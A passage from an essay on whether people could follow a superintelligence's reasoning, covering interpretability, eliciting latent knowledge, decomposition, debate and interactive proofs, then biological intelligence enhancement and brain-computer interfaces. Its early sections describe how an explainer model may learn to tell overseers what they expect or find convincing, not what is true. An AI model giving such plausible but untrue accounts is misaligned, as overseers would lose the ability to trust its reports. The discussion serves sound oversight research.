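These doubts matter more for some purposes than for others. A chemist who wants to know why a drug should work can manage with the main reason and a few gaps, but a regulator who has to be sure that the model had no other reason for recommending the drug needs a complete explanation. Even where interpretability is unreliable on its own, it can be useful alongside the model's chain of thought. The two methods are likely to make different mistakes, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either alone. If thousands of AI systems eventually work on the problem, today's failures may be a poor guide to what is possible.

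### A true translation and a convincing one

An AI system could also translate another system's reasoning, or its activations, into ordinary language. It could adapt its account to what each listener already knows and answer as many questions as they liked. The difficulty is making sure the account is true.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model contains but doesn't necessarily report. Suppose an AI system predicts patients' recoveries so well that its activations must record whether each patient's liver is damaged. Its developers train a second system, the explainer, to answer the question "Is the liver damaged?" They reward it whenever its answer matches the judgement of doctors, who rely on blood tests.

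The explainer could earn those rewards by learning either to translate the activations or to predict what the doctors would conclude from the blood tests. The two methods give different answers only when the tests are misleading, for instance when the liver is damaged but the results look normal, and those are the cases in which doctors most need the explainer. Training even favours the imitator over the translator, because if the doctors are right in 980 cases out of 1,000, a perfect translator will agree with them 980 times, while a perfect imitator will agree with them every time.

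The developers could check some cases with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy, and then both would have to match its result. But other questions will have no available test, and people would most want a superintelligence's help with those. Reasons are also harder to check than facts. A biopsy can settle whether a liver is damaged, but no comparable test can show why a machine prefers one constitution to another. If people reward the explanations they find clear and satisfying, they will get more of them, whether or not they are true.

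This is probably the best support for the premise that simple explanations leave people to take things on trust. But if the explainer says that the system advised against surgery because of the patient's age, the listener can change the age and see whether the advice changes, much as the loan applicant could. Researchers could also replace the pattern for old age inside the model, as they did with the spider. These tests will expose many false explanations, but they will miss any that fail only in cases nobody thought to try.

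### Dividing the question

People can also use decomposition, splitting a hard question into easier ones until each is small enough for a person to judge, rather than rely on one grand explanation. Whether a dam is safe might depend on how strong the rock is, how large the worst flood could be and how well the concrete will age. The flood question splits again into rainfall, snow and the shape of the valley, until somebody only has to check a measurement or a short calculation. AI systems can suggest the divisions and draft the answers. The tree of summaries has a similar structure, but it divides an existing text rather than a question.

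This method needs very accurate answers. If the conclusion depends on a thousand small answers and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. How the question is divided matters as much as the answers. If nobody includes earthquakes in the list, every answer could be correct and the dam could still fail. Noticing the omission takes some understanding of dams, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Some judgements may not divide at all. A chess grandmaster who senses that an attack will succeed often can't break that feeling into parts that a beginner could assess.

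### Letting two machines argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges which has the better case. Each system can look for flaws in the other's case that the judge would never find. In the million-page plan for a health service, random checks would probably miss a single misleading summary, but an opponent that knew where it was could show it to the judge. It could also put the two pages about the liver drugs side by side, so the judge wouldn't have to read the rest.

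In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent of the time after a debate between two language models that had the text and could quote from it. They could easily have understood the stories if they had read them, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would help people who lack the concepts needed to understand the material.

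Debate can also fail if an argument is so long that the opponent is sure it contains a mistake but can't find it. The judge then sees a detailed argument on one side and a vague objection on the other. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after trying out debates between people. Two models with similar training might also make the same mistake, and neither would point it out. Even in a perfect debate, the judge sees only the point in dispute, so they can have good grounds for choosing an answer without having a general idea of why it is right.

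### Being rightly convinced without understanding

Sometimes such grounds are very strong. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend tells you that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You show her one in each hand, put them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show her again, and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers you can be confident that the balls differ, though you still can't see the difference and have learned nothing about colour.

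This is a simple interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A weak checker asks a much more powerful prover random questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim.

The method also works for calculations far too long for the checker to repeat. Take the formula 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its values for the four combinations add up to 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 10. The checker asks for the total over *y* alone, written as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 7*x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, for a total of 9. To defend its false claim, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 8*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 9, for a total of 10.

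The checker now picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, but the true one gives 36, so the prover has to defend another false claim, that the total over *y* is 41 when *x* is 5. It might send 15 + 11*y*, which gives 15 when *y* is 0 and 26 when *y* is 1, for a total of 41. The checker then picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The prover's formula gives 48, but the original formula gives 10 + 3 + 45 = 58, so the checker catches the lie. The prover could have escaped only if one of the random numbers had been a point where its false formula agreed with the true one, and each false formula has at most one such point because two different straight lines cross at most once.

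This is more work than adding up four combinations, but with 50 variables there are more than a quadrillion combinations, and the checker needs only 50 rounds and one final calculation. If the formula is as simple as this one in each variable and the checker picks each number from a million possibilities, a false claim has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being accepted. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that interactive proofs can cover an enormous range of questions. For example, a prover that could play the board game Hex perfectly could convince someone with an ordinary computer that a position was winning, on a board of any size, without making that person any better at Hex.

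Interactive proofs and computer-checked formal proofs show that people can sometimes rely on a result without understanding the reasoning behind it, so the first premise of the argument for enhancement isn't true in general. The checker doesn't have to understand the prover, trust it or be anywhere near as intelligent. The colour-blind person can verify a claim about an experience they don't have, so some mental limits needn't prevent people from verifying a claim.

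People do have to understand the claim itself. You could test whether the balls were different because you already knew what "different" meant. If the friend had said that the balls differed in a way you had no concept of, the same test would have shown that she could tell them apart, but not that the difference was what she said it was, or why you should care about it. The guarantee for calculations also requires an exact statement, such as "this formula adds up to 9", rather than one like "this reform will make people healthier".

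For the second kind of claim, the premise is still plausible, and people would need debates, partial explanations and small-scale trials to judge such claims. Mathematics could help with part of the problem. A government could ask for a proof that a reform is the cheapest way to meet its targets in a particular economic model, but it would still need people who could notice if the model left out something important.

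## Raising human intelligence by biological means

If a machine can't explain its reasoning well enough for people as they are, people could try to get better at following it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) surveys ways to raise human intelligence, starting with a table of estimates that he calls "made-up numbers". He wants people who can solve philosophical problems that he thinks nobody now alive could solve before AGI arrives, rather than people who can follow a machine's reasoning. For this he wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average, which means an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points.

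Anyone proposing to raise human intelligence biologically has to explain why evolution hasn't already done it. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it. Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this problem. For example, a cleverer brain might use more energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but hardly matters now. People may also value intelligence more than the number of their descendants, which is all that evolution selects for.

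### Drugs and stimulation

Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce" without giving data. The data on drugs mostly support him. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose of a stimulant. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ test, gains of that size would be about three points and two points, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

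Stimulants may make people worse at hard problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested 40 people on three stimulants and a placebo, asking them to choose the most valuable set of items they could pack within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well. The same could happen to someone trying to follow a difficult argument, and they would probably feel that they were working hard.

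Electrical stimulation has had somewhat better results in older people. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later. Benson-Tilsen suspects that such stimulation mostly removes obstacles to thinking and doesn't raise a person's best performance. The results fit that view, since memory usually declines at these ages. Drugs and stimulation do at least work on adults, which avoids the wait for a child to grow up.

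### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics usually produce several embryos for a couple and transfer one. Some companies now read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of tiny statistical associations between genetic variants and a trait. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes one of them, Herasight, which scores embryos for height, longevity and IQ. The companies help parents choose among the embryos they already have, without changing any DNA.

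A short formula gives the average benefit of transferring the embryo with the highest score:

expected gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The accuracy of the score, *r*, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and *s* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. Siblings differ less than strangers do. If half of the variance in IQ lies within families, *s* is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or 10.6 points.

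Suppose *r*, the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings, is 0.3. The highest-scoring of ten embryos will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the group's mean score, but its expected IQ will be only 0.3 times as many standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings is about 10.6 points, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

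Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain. Selecting from a hundred embryos would give about 8 IQ points, and selecting from a thousand about 10. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev also describes these diminishing returns in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, and adds that even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for one couple.

### How accurate the scores are

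The result therefore depends mainly on *r*, and companies and their critics disagree about its value. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested a score built with data from a 2018 genetic study on twins from England and Wales. At age 25, the score's correlation with intelligence was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 between fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings.

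The correlation falls among siblings because a polygenic score partly reflects differences between families. People with higher scores tend to have parents with higher scores, who on average have more education and money, and clever people tend to marry each other. These patterns help predict which of two strangers will do better on a test, but they don't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents.

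In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a much better score. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the Nucleus founder wrote that the new model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company's technical paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest and the lowest of ten embryos. But parents who don't use the service will on average get an average embryo, not the lowest, so the paper puts the benefit at half the gap, about 7 points.

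Nucleus reports that its score accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings. The square root of 0.19 is 0.44, and using this as *r* in the formula gives 7.1 points. The company's arithmetic is therefore correct, and only the 19 per cent figure is in question.

Gusev had calculated that even the best possible score of this type would account for only 14 per cent, which gives a gain of 6 points. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Nucleus used a reasoning test that takes a few minutes and then adjusted the result for the test's unreliability. Published estimates suggest that only about 60 per cent of the variation in scores on this test reflects lasting differences between people. The same adjustment would raise Gusev's 14 per cent to about 23, so the company's figure isn't impossible. Without the adjustment, Nucleus's score would account for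 11 to 12 per cent, and the gain would be about 5.5 points. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability rather than the score on a short test.

| Basis for *r* | *r* | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins aged 25 | 0.15 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Example above | 0.30 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Gusev's ceiling | 0.37 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
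| Nucleus's claim | 0.44 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

Freedom Bunker also cites a 2019 study in the journal *Cell*, which estimated gains of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. Scores have probably improved since then as researchers have gathered more data, so 0.3 seems a fair present-day figure for *r*, though it could easily be too high. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that the scores work less well for people whose ancestry isn't European. According to the same article, little compels companies to be transparent about the studies behind their products.

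You also can't predict much about one child from an average gain. If you guess that the higher-scoring of two siblings is the more intelligent, you will be right about 55 per cent of the time with the twins' figure and 64 per cent with Nucleus's. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September that the company stop implying it can accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's IQ score differs by an average of 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

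The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls this kind of screening "a nascent and unproven technology" and says clinics shouldn't use it outside research. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rules out using it to choose traits unrelated to health. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided.

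So far, the evidence for embryo selection comes from siblings conceived in the ordinary way. Nobody has shown the gain in intelligence in children selected as embryos, because such children are few and too young. City News Service's *Super babies?*, drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation, puts the number of screened children worldwide at several hundred in 2025, the oldest a little over five. A child from an embryo chosen today would be ready to start work as a researcher around 2050.

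### Selecting again and again

Selecting embryos repeatedly could produce much larger gains than selecting once. A laboratory would pick the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, and turn those cells into eggs or sperm. It would then combine them with eggs or sperm from another family's best embryo and select again among the resulting embryos. Each generation would take months instead of decades.

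In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing one of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points, and that five rounds would gain up to 65. They assumed an excellent score, for which *r* × *s* is 7.5 points. With the figures in the example above, *r* × *s* is only 3.2 points, and five rounds would gain at most 25. The true total would be lower, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs.

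Benson-Tilsen prefers a version that works on cells in a dish, without creating embryos along the way. The cells would go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes to make eggs and sperm, and the laboratory would keep the best results each time. If somebody can get this to work, he thinks a laboratory could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. Existing scores account for over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so he reckons each standard deviation of score is worth at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ, which would give the child a gain of about 50 points.

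That conversion rate is again the weak point. Ten standard deviations of score would be worth about 22 points using the correlation between the twins, but 65 using Nucleus's. The link between scores and ability might also change at such high scores. The twin study found no sign of this among its highest and lowest scorers, but they were ordinary people, and a score ten standard deviations above average is far higher than that of anyone who has ever lived.

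Gusev gives another reason to be careful. In one analysis of IQ, the effects of variants in children had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents, so the two tended to point in opposite directions. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it suggests that polygenic scores mix influences researchers don't yet understand, and repeated selection would amplify all of them.

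Parts of the process have worked in mice. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan has turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile young. Work with human cells is much further behind. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used the nuclei of human skin cells to make 82 eggs, which it then fertilised. Only about 9 per cent developed to the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, and these had abnormal chromosomes. City News Service reports that Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hopes to make human eggs from blood cells, but this research is also at an early stage. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, an embryo-screening company, considers laboratory-made eggs and sperm a priority because they would give parents many more embryos to choose from.

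The hardest step, according to Benson-Tilsen, is giving the final cell the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA that controls which genes are active. An embryo with the wrong pattern won't develop normally, and nobody knows how to produce the right pattern reliably. Once somebody learns how, the first children will still need 20 to 25 years to grow up and train.

### Editing genes

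A laboratory could edit an embryo's genes to produce a good combination of variants instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing one gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. Nobody has edited an embryo for intelligence and let it develop into a child.

Intelligence would take far more edits. Suppose it depended on 10,000 variants with equal effects, each with a helpful and an unhelpful form that are equally common. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, replacing one copy of an unhelpful form would add 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would then need 100 correct edits, and Benson-Tilsen's target of a 105-point gain would need 700.

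Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A score can use a variant that does nothing, as long as people usually inherit it with one that affects the brain, because selecting embryos with the first variant then usually selects the useful one too. Editing only the first variant would achieve nothing, and for most of the associations in a score, researchers can't yet say which variant is responsible.

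Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor they had designed to correct a mutation in his liver. The same year, researchers corrected the mutations behind a severe movement disorder in the brains of newborn mice. Both teams were repairing a single known fault, but an editor meant to raise intelligence would have to reach billions of brain cells and make many changes in each. Benson-Tilsen notes that editors can damage DNA, that some cells would receive no edits, and that many of the relevant genes act in childhood. His "optimistic ceiling" for the method is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is much more than embryo selection offers, but no experiments in people support it yet.

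Benson-Tilsen also mentions two methods that could work on adults without changing their genes. One would use the body's own signalling molecules to restore a child's ability to learn. A small experiment from 2013 gives a hint of this: men who took the epilepsy drug valproate got better at naming musical notes by ear, a skill that people normally acquire only in early childhood. The other method would transplant at least a hundred million new neurons into the brain, about a thousandth of the number already there. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage. He says that the new cells might not connect usefully, and that thinking may depend more on long-range wiring than on the number of neurons.

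### What seven standard deviations would mean

On present evidence, none of these methods comes near Benson-Tilsen's goal. Choosing among ten embryos yields a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, and he estimates that repeated selection would yield 3.3, less than half of what he wants. The process would start from a higher baseline if the parents were exceptionally able.

Selective breeding has changed animals enormously. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2, far outside the range of the birds breeders started with. Modern meat chickens also have more leg and heart problems. So it would be rash to assume that human intelligence is already near a biological limit, or that raising it would have no side effects.

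But an IQ, such as Yampolskiy's example of 250, only ranks a person against other people, unlike a chicken's weight, which doesn't depend on what other chickens weigh. Most tests stop at around 160 because test makers try out their questions on a few thousand people, and almost none of them are above that level. By Benson-Tilsen's figures, about one person in a trillion is seven standard deviations above the average. Among the eight billion people alive, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that anyone is at that level, so test makers would have nobody to try harder questions on.

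In the simple model of 10,000 variants, a person with the helpful form of every variant would gain 1,500 points and have an IQ of 1,600. Nobody knows what such a score could mean. Adding up small effects predicts the differences between ordinary people well, but it must stop working at some unknown distance from the ordinary range.

### What very high ability predicts

Researchers can at least study the effects of differences in ability near the top of the existing human range. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which identified American children of 12 and 13 in the top 1 per cent of ability and followed them into middle age. He gave them the SAT, an entrance test for university applicants about five years older. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to show the differences between them, but their SAT scores varied widely.

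In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), Robertson, Smeets and colleagues divided members of the top 1 per cent into quarters by their mathematics scores. Doctorates, patents and scientific publications were more common in the top quarter than in the bottom one. Better degrees don't seem to explain all of this difference. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared participants with the same level of degree and found that those with higher childhood scores still published and patented more. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, and 44 per cent of them had doctorates by the age of 38.

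The studies show no sign of a level above which more ability stops being useful, but they cover a narrow range. The top 1 per cent starts at an IQ of about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156, which is still 49 points below 205. High scores at 12 bring opportunities, such as special courses and attentive teachers, that could account for some of the later success. Test scores also miss some people who go on to do exceptional work. When Lewis Terman searched California for gifted children in the 1920s, he tested and rejected William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

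A more serious difficulty is that these studies count achievements such as patents, which mostly depend on finding something first. Understanding what somebody else has found is easier. It took Albert Einstein to discover general relativity, but thousands of students with much less ability now learn it every year. If the machine makes the discoveries, people only need to understand them. No study has tested whether people in the top 1 in 10,000 can understand ideas that others in the top 1 per cent can't, given good teaching and plenty of time.

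Very able people can clearly learn faster. Stanley and his wife Barbara reported in 1986 that very able young teenagers had learned a year of high-school biology, chemistry or physics in three weeks. They were studying all day, so comparing three weeks with a year overstates the time they saved, but they did save some.

### Which limits biology could lift

More intelligence would probably improve working memory, because people who do well on IQ tests also tend to hold more in mind at once. If adults hold four chunks on average, with a standard deviation of one, and capacity correlates with IQ at 0.6, somebody seven standard deviations above the average in IQ would be expected to hold about eight. That person could take in five-way interactions, at which Halford's academics did no better than chance, but would still hold far fewer items than a machine that considers thousands together. The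 5 IQ points from choosing among embryos would add a fifth of a chunk.

Biology could do even less to make people read and think faster. Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. In the earlier example, keeping up with 1,000 copies of an AI model took almost 9,500 average readers. It would still take 7,500 if they all read 300 words a minute. Neurons are slow, and no combination of human genes is likely to make them thousands of times faster.

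The effect on which concepts people can form is harder to predict. More intelligent people learn new concepts faster, and a larger working memory makes it easier to build complicated ideas from simpler ones. If a patient learner can grasp any concept, as Deutsch believes, these gains would help a good deal. But the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours only recombine variants that people already carry. He describes this as copying nature's work, since researchers can identify genomes associated with high intelligence without knowing how the brain produces it. The result would most likely be an unusually capable mind of the kind people already have. If McGinn is right that human minds can't form certain concepts, there is no reason to expect a more capable human mind to form them.

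Very able people can also help others to understand. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman introduced simple diagrams for keeping track of how particles interact, and graduate students were soon using them for calculations that had been hard even for leading physicists. A few people with unusual ability might similarly find a picture or notation that makes a machine's reasoning easy to follow, even for people without any enhancement.

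## Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface connects a brain to a machine, while drugs and genetic changes can change how well the brain works on its own. Unlike most genetic methods, an interface works on adults. Surgeons have mostly implanted these devices in people with paralysis or other serious illnesses, to let them use a computer or speak. No company or laboratory has yet shown that one helps a healthy person follow a difficult argument.

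### From neurons to a moving cursor

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect as tiny changes in voltage. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. *Neuroscience of Behavior* explains that the combined activity of the neurons there reflects the direction and speed of a movement. This is still true when somebody tries to move a paralysed hand.

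Software called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. Suppose it used only two neurons. One normally fires 20 times a second and speeds up when the person tries to move right. The other normally fires 15 times a second and speeds up for left. The decoder might calculate:

speed to the right = 0.5 × (*a* − 20) − 0.3 × (*b* − 15)

Here *a* and *b* are the two firing rates, and the speed is in centimetres a second. If the first neuron's rate rises to 30 and the second's falls to 5, the cursor moves right at 5 + 3 = 8 centimetres a second. A real decoder combines hundreds of signals, often with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

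To find the weights, researchers ask the person to imagine moving towards targets on a screen. Because they know where each target is, the software can adjust the weights until its output points towards the target. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises Neuralink's own publications, says participants begin by trying to move a hand and within minutes stop thinking about the hand.

No decoder can recover an intention that leaves no trace in the recorded signals. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* formalizes this condition and shows that a trace isn't always enough. Suppose somebody means "yes" nine times out of ten, and a certain signal raises the probability of "no" from 10 to 30 per cent. The signal carries information, but "yes" is still the best guess. An implant in the motor cortex can therefore reveal where someone wants the cursor to go, but probably not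 the reasoning behind that choice.

### Measuring the speed of a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of targets, one of which lights up at a time. The achieved bitrate is:

bitrate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time

*N* is the number of targets. The logarithm is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one target. The formula subtracts 1 because it comes from typing tests, where one key only deletes mistakes. It subtracts wrong selections because undoing each one would take a correct selection.

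Suppose a person makes 55 correct selections and 5 wrong ones in 60 seconds on a grid of 35 by 35, which has 1,225 targets. The base-2 logarithm of 1,224 is about 10.26, so the bitrate is 10.26 × (55 − 5) / 60, or about 8.5 bits a second. On a grid of only 36 targets, the same person would need a net 100 correct selections a minute to reach the same bitrate.

In 2017 an academic team led by Chethan Pandarinath reported roughly 4 bits a second. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says that people without paralysis average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, that several of its participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* that the company claimed a record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026. That rate would be about 66 net correct selections a minute on the 1,225-target grid.

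These are impressive results for people who can't move their hands, but Neuralink reported them itself. They are also hard to compare with other studies. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used a measure based on the size and distance of the targets, found only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse. Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, reached 0.3 to 0.5. Judging by Neuralink's figures on the grid test, its best users seem to have caught up with people using a mouse. But matching a hand-operated mouse doesn't resolve Musk's complaint that hands are too slow.

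### Decoding speech

A speech decoder works in a similar way. When somebody tries to speak, the software counts spikes in intervals of a few hundredths of a second, and a neural network estimates which speech sound the person is attempting in each interval. A language model then uses these estimates to find a likely sentence. If the network rates "n" and "m" about equally likely at the start of a word, the language model will choose "nice to meet you" over "mice to meet you".

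In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported a system of this kind, and Sean Metzger and colleagues reported another that used electrodes on the surface of the brain. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who used his implant for conversations over more than eight months. Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, is newer. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that the company has reached 75 words a minute with a prototype.

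| System | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues (2023) | 78 | about 25% |
| Card and colleagues (2024) | about 32 | 2.5% |
| Neuralink (2026) | 75 | not published |

The missing accuracy figure matters because there is a trade-off between accuracy and speed. If a quarter of the words are wrong, a ten-word sentence contains two or three mistakes, while Card's participant could expect one in 40 words. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* notes that Neuralink has given no exact accuracy figures, and Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* says peer-reviewed data are still pending. Moran's *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (2026) describes speeds "approaching natural conversation", but even 75 words a minute is less than half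 the 160 that guidelines recommend for comfortable narration.

These systems read speech, which is already the result of thinking. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes them as intercepting a motor command on its way to the muscles, and concludes that the patient's private thoughts "remain untouched". This slightly overstates the separation, because Erin Kunz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the motor cortex also carries traces of inner speech. They could decode imagined sentences with up to 74 per cent accuracy. However, much of what goes into understanding something is never put into words, even silently.

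### The companies in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag, with trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The company claims its implant has caused no serious side effects. The implant's threads pulled out of position in the first participant's brain, and Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people after it changed its methods. By the end of October, no health regulator had approved the implant for use outside research.

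Neuralink's rivals differ mainly in how far into the brain they go. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but records less detail. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface, and in 2025 American regulators cleared it for up to 30 days of use. Paradromics, whose electrodes go into the brain as Neuralink's do, received permission that year for a trial aimed at restoring speech.

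Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has the ambitions closest to merging humans with machines. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors, and plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound rather than electrodes. If this works, it might reach many more neurons with much less surgery. At launch, the company was a research project with no human results to compare with Neuralink's.

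Business Today reports that Neuralink is testing a feature for its implant in which a user thinks "Hey Neuralink" and an agent based on Grok, Musk's AI model, carries out a task. This could greatly help someone who can't type. But the agent's reasoning happens outside the user's brain, and the user learns no more about it than someone who typed the same request. The feature fits niplav's complaint that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction, since a person at a keyboard can already do the same things with the computer.

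### Writing to the brain

Someone who wants to understand a superintelligence needs information to go from the computer into the brain. An electrode can make nearby neurons fire by passing a small current through the tissue, but it usually activates many of them at once, in a pattern unlike any the brain produces by itself.

Vision has received the most work. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) call retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient was still legally blind after decades of effort. Their evidence dates from 2020, and newer results are better. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported on PRIMA, an implant that replaces lost light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sends it images in infrared light. Of the 32 people who completed a year of the trial, 26 could read at least ten more letters on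 an eye chart, and 27 used the device at home to read numbers or words. The chip has 378 pixels, compared with about a million nerve fibres connecting the eye to the brain.

Other researchers stimulate the visual cortex directly. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues switched electrodes on one after another so that blind volunteers saw a moving spot of light trace a letter, as you might trace one on somebody's palm. The volunteers recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. An average reader takes in about 1,200 letters a minute, which is about 14 times faster.

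The clearest result for touch comes from one paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) added stimulation that made him feel contact in his own hand when the robot touched an object. His median time to grasp an object and move it fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. A single crude sensation helped this much because it let him feel when the robot had a firm grip, which he couldn't easily see.

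Research on memory comes closer to what supporters of merging have in mind. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They recorded each patient's firing patterns during successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patient looked at new pictures. Short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37 per cent over the patients' normal scores. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated a different region, and only when brain activity suggested that the patient would fail to remember a word. Patients recalled about 15 per cent more words.

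In both studies, patients saw the pictures and words in the usual way, and stimulation helped them remember what they had seen, but neither team implanted a memory. Stimulation might also help someone studying a machine's reasoning, but they would still have to read and understand an explanation first.

### Musk's bandwidth problem

Musk's case for Neuralink is that people and computers exchange information too slowly. "You just can't communicate through your fingers", he said in a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, and he hoped that a faster connection would let people live in symbiosis with AI. In October 2026 he promised that the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

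Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reply that fingers aren't the bottleneck. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. After a "q", for example, you can almost always predict the "u". So the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

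Some of their examples hardly depend on fast movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion memorised the order of a pack of cards, which takes 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second.

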